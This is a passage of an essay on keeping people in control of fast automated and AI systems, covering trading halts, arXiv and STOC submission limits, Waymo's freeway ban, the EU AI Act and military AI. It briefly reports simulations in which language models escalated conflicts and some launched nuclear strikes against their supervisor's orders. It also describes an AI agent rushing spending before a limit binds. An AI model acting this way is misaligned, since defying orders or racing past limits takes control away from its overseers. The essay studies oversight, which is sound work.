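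The hardest exceptions to catch are those that look routine to the agent, but people harmed by them can report some. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress relies on "fire alarms", complaints from people whom government agencies have harmed, and seldom looks for misconduct itself. The wholesaler could similarly give its suppliers a phone number that reaches a person. But this works only if the people harmed notice and bother to complain, and Cigna expected just one patient in twenty to appeal.

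### Automatic stops

Complaints arrive too late when losses grow by the minute. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours, according to a report that September by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

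Trading volume was a bad guide that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

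Individual shares kept falling for a while, and some sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, but most prices had recovered by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

No person could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. The regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash, and in 2015 American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. The halt helped because the exchange had chosen its trigger beforehand, so nobody needed to understand the crash to interrupt it.

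Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had no working way to stop its trading software. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered old code that kept trading after it had filled the orders. While handling 212 small orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued the firm, and a rival took it over the next year.

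Knight's staff had the authority to stop trading at any time. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, which would have passed the limit in the first second if they had grown at a steady pace.

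American exchanges now halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. They also pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the recent average price. These halts protect the market as a whole but wouldn't necessarily save a firm like Knight, which can lose a lot of money across 154 stocks without moving most of their prices very far.

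Research is divided on whether trading halts calm a market. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and prices were 50% to 115% more volatile than after the movements without one. Exchanges often halt trading in a share because of important news, which may explain part of the difference.

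Traders may also rush to sell before a halt locks them in. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could make prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely. Something similar happened in China in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On the fourth day, the market fell to the first threshold within 15 minutes, reopened, and reached the second almost at once. The authorities suspended the system that evening. American halts worked better in March 2020, when the market reached the 7% threshold four times. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found that the halts had worked as intended and saw little sign of a rush, although its members had helped to design them. The halts didn't prevent large losses, and the index closed 12% down on 16 March.

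An AI agent with a daily spending limit might behave like those Chinese traders and rush to order everything before the limit stops it. A firm could reduce this problem by slowing the agent's spending as it approaches the limit. False alarms are another problem. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Many of the funds held shares that weren't trading normally either, so nobody could tell what the funds were worth.

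Nuclear engineers use automation to give people time. In several countries, they design plants so that automatic systems keep the reactor safe for the first 30 minutes after a fault without any action from operators. An AI company could similarly have software isolate an agent that behaves strangely, giving staff time to investigate. This requires a safe state to return to, so it would work for a firm's purchasing, which can stop for an hour without much harm, but not for a hospital's intensive-care unit, which has to keep running.

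### Making fast systems wait

Institutions can also protect people's time by limiting how much a fast system may send them. arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, depends on volunteer moderators to check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that people used to be unable to write papers fast enough to seriously overload the moderators. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has therefore temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month while it improves its tools.

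Despite the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was an increase of 4.4%, but October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, may also have added to the total, because it had a deadline on 2 November and required authors to put every paper on arXiv before submitting it. One month's figures can't show how many submissions arXiv would have received without the cap.

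A limit on each person doesn't limit the total, because more people can submit. The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so a team of five can still post ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. In a critical essay drafted with Claude, Avasthi (2026) noted that paper mills, which mass-produce papers for money, could do the same, while an honest laboratory with three finished papers has to wait.

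However, total submissions may be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). If the cap makes those authors submit fewer papers, honest authors may wait less even while the total grows. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped accepting some kinds of computer science papers, required newcomers to be endorsed by an established author, and in May announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

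Avasthi's deeper objection is that the cap ties the growth of the scientific record to how much time volunteers have rather than to how much science people are doing. The essay proposes that authors attach their data, code and a history of how they did the work, so that software can check papers and people need only review the doubtful ones. This would relieve the moderators and also leave the real decision on most papers to the software. That may be a good trade for an archive that only screens papers and lets other scientists judge them later, but a hospital approving treatments would have more to lose.

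STOC also limits each author to five papers, but its main experiment tests whether an author understands the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Each submission for the 2027 conference therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

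The rules didn't keep the number of submissions down. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. Its list in early November had 1,665, before any could be removed at the video deadline. An equal split among the 99 committee members would give each of them 17 papers instead of eight. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA, another theory conference, and tripled to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

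The video puts most of the work on the authors. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without judging the mathematics. If one committee member watched each 25-minute video, the committee would spend 694 hours in total, or seven hours per member, which is far less time than checking 1,665 long proofs takes.

An author could still rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of the reviewers' time. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the test works. The idea would suit large business decisions. Before signing a ten-year lease that an AI agent has negotiated, a manager could be required to explain it to a colleague who is free to ask anything. The colleague could then tell, before the lease took effect,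 whether the manager's approval was only nominal, which a signature can't show.

Both institutions can insist on a human pace because they offer something that authors can't easily get elsewhere. Publishing a paper at STOC advances careers partly because the committee rejects so many submissions. The wholesaler lacks this advantage because customers who dislike waiting can buy from a rival.

Customers could remove that pressure by no longer rewarding speed. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this for stock exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders and match them all at once, perhaps every tenth of a second, so a trader who was a millionth of a second faster would rarely gain anything. Similarly, the wholesaler's customers could wait until five o'clock to open all their offers. The wholesaler's reviewers would then have until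 five to check each contract, and dropping the reviewers would cost the firm $2 million a year without winning any business. Governments already buy this way when they invite sealed bids.

### Outside authorities

A regulator can govern a system far faster than itself if it controls the system's permission to operate. Waymo's driverless cars make many driving decisions every second. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues their permits, can't review any of those decisions in time, but in November 2026 it barred the cars from the state's freeways.

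The trouble began on 18 May, when several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo suspended its freeway service and updated the software in a recall. By the end of July, the cars were about to return, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction area. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California DMV's order took effect on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety".

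The order came five days after the last of these incidents but nearly six months after the first. In between, the state relied on a correction that didn't last. The response was slow, but the damage was limited. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incident of 5 November. The same delay would be much more dangerous with a system whose errors spread from one copy to the next.

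California's order led Waymo to pause all its freeway service, including in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To resume in California, the company has to show that its cars can reliably deal with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The burden of proof therefore falls on Waymo, whose cars act faster than regulators can, and the state loses nothing by taking its time.

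The ban may make some passengers less safe, though. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If this holds on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries by putting people back in ordinary cars. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel, and it doesn't show how the cars behave around road workers. The order still allows the cars on city streets, which limits the harm to passengers.

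The department also had unusually good information. Road workers and police saw what the cars did, and a video of the chase spread online. Bystanders can't see an AI agent negotiate a slightly unfair contract, so a regulator of such agents would need access to their records, and staff or software able to read them.

Legislators can instead require companies to have people oversee their AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two people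 to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU planned to start these duties in August 2026 but postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The act won't cover the armed forces or many business decisions, probably including the wholesaler's orders.

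Such laws can lead people to approve many decisions without really reviewing them. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a case or require reviewers to catch a certain share of planted errors. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that people can really oversee it. The American laws that required doctors to review insurance refusals support his view, because Cigna's doctors could comply in 1.2 seconds.

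Courts can look beyond who formally approved a decision and examine what actually determined it. European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks, which then made the loan decisions themselves. The court ruled that the score could count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. However, a court can usually examine the score's influence only after someone has been refused a loan and sued.

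### Asking a rival to keep people in charge

No outside authority can revoke a great power's permission to fight, so states have to restrain one another. Fujimoto and Benz propose that each state insist on human control of its adversaries' forces. They think autonomous systems built to achieve military goals, without human compassion, could be more dangerous than human officers the state doesn't trust.

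Researchers have run experiments in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current military systems. Still, a state would be reckless to assume that its enemy's software had no such faults.

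Whether restraint can last depends partly on how much states fear accidents. Suppose that when a state automates its forces, it gains 3 points and its rival loses 3, but the added risk of accidental war takes 2 points from each. A state that automates alone gains 1 point overall, and its rival loses 5. If both automate, the advantages cancel, the risks add up, and each loses 4. Each state therefore does better by automating, whatever the other does. If the risk takes 4 points from each instead, neither gains by automating, even if the other has done so. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore change what states do without any treaty.

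Governments would also need ways to talk to each other. If an automated weapon attacks by mistake, the government responsible has to convince its enemy that it was a mistake, and it may not be able to explain why it happened. Fujimoto and Benz want states to set up channels for this before deploying such weapons. Faster crises would also leave them less time. Forethought calculates that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours if it had happened ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that a decision within a day would have been "filled with far more risks".

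Critics object that openness exposes military weaknesses, and that agreements mean little when interests conflict. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no formal verification system since it opened for signature in 1972, partly because the same research serves medicine and war. Software is even harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use, but this wouldn't show whether a person had made a particular decision.

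Response times might partly show whether people control a state's forces. If a force reacts within a second during an exercise, no person made the decision. A state could fake human control by adding a delay, but the delay would still give its rival extra time, at least until the state removed it in a war.

### Do checkpoints hold?

As Luuk's simulation suggested, compulsory checkpoints slow the most capable systems most. If one agent takes 50 hours to do a job and another takes 1 hour, a compulsory 10-hour wait raises their totals to 60 and 11 hours. The faster agent goes from being 50 times as fast to about 5.5 times as fast, and spends 91% of its time waiting.

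The opposing view is that competition erodes checkpoints, and the same arithmetic supports it. Removing the wait would make the slow agent's owner 1.2 times as productive and the fast agent's owner 11 times as productive. So the more a checkpoint slows a system, the more the system's owner gains by removing it. Luuk accepts that commercial pressure encourages firms to weaken approval steps, and his model leaves out competitive races.

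Which view is right seems to depend on who can remove the checkpoint and whether rivals have to stop there too. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares, but brokers could send their orders to exchanges that hadn't. Regulators then introduced pauses that apply on every exchange at once. These have lasted more than 16 years in one of the world's most competitive industries, because no trader loses business to another during a pause that stops them both. Anthropic's promise to pause bound only Anthropic and lasted less than three years.

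Even a universal checkpoint is useless if the system can bypass it. Luuk gives the example of money transferred at machine speed, where the damage may be done before anyone responds. For the most important actions, he would require a physical safeguard, such as a hardware key or the presence of several people, so that software can't carry them out alone.

| Kind of decision | Suitable arrangement | Condition for it to work |
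|---|---|---|
| Frequent, similar and easy to reverse, such as restocking | rules, with questions for people | the agents can't change the rules |
| Liable to cause losses that grow within minutes, such as trading or payments | automatic stop | stopping is safe, and the firm has tested the stop |
| Rare, hard to reverse and able to wait, such as a merger | compulsory delay, and a person who has to explain the decision | rivals have to wait too, or gain little by going first |
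| Dangerous mainly to outsiders, such as driving on freeways | a regulator that controls the permit | people can see the harm and report it |
| Use of force between states | mutual restraint, with channels for explaining accidents | both sides fear accidents enough |

Some decisions suit none of these methods. A warship's defences may have only seconds to respond to a missile, nobody can take back the response, and switching the defences off could sink the ship. Its officers can decide only in advance, by choosing where and at what the system may fire, and when to turn it on. This keeps them in control as long as the situation is one they anticipated.
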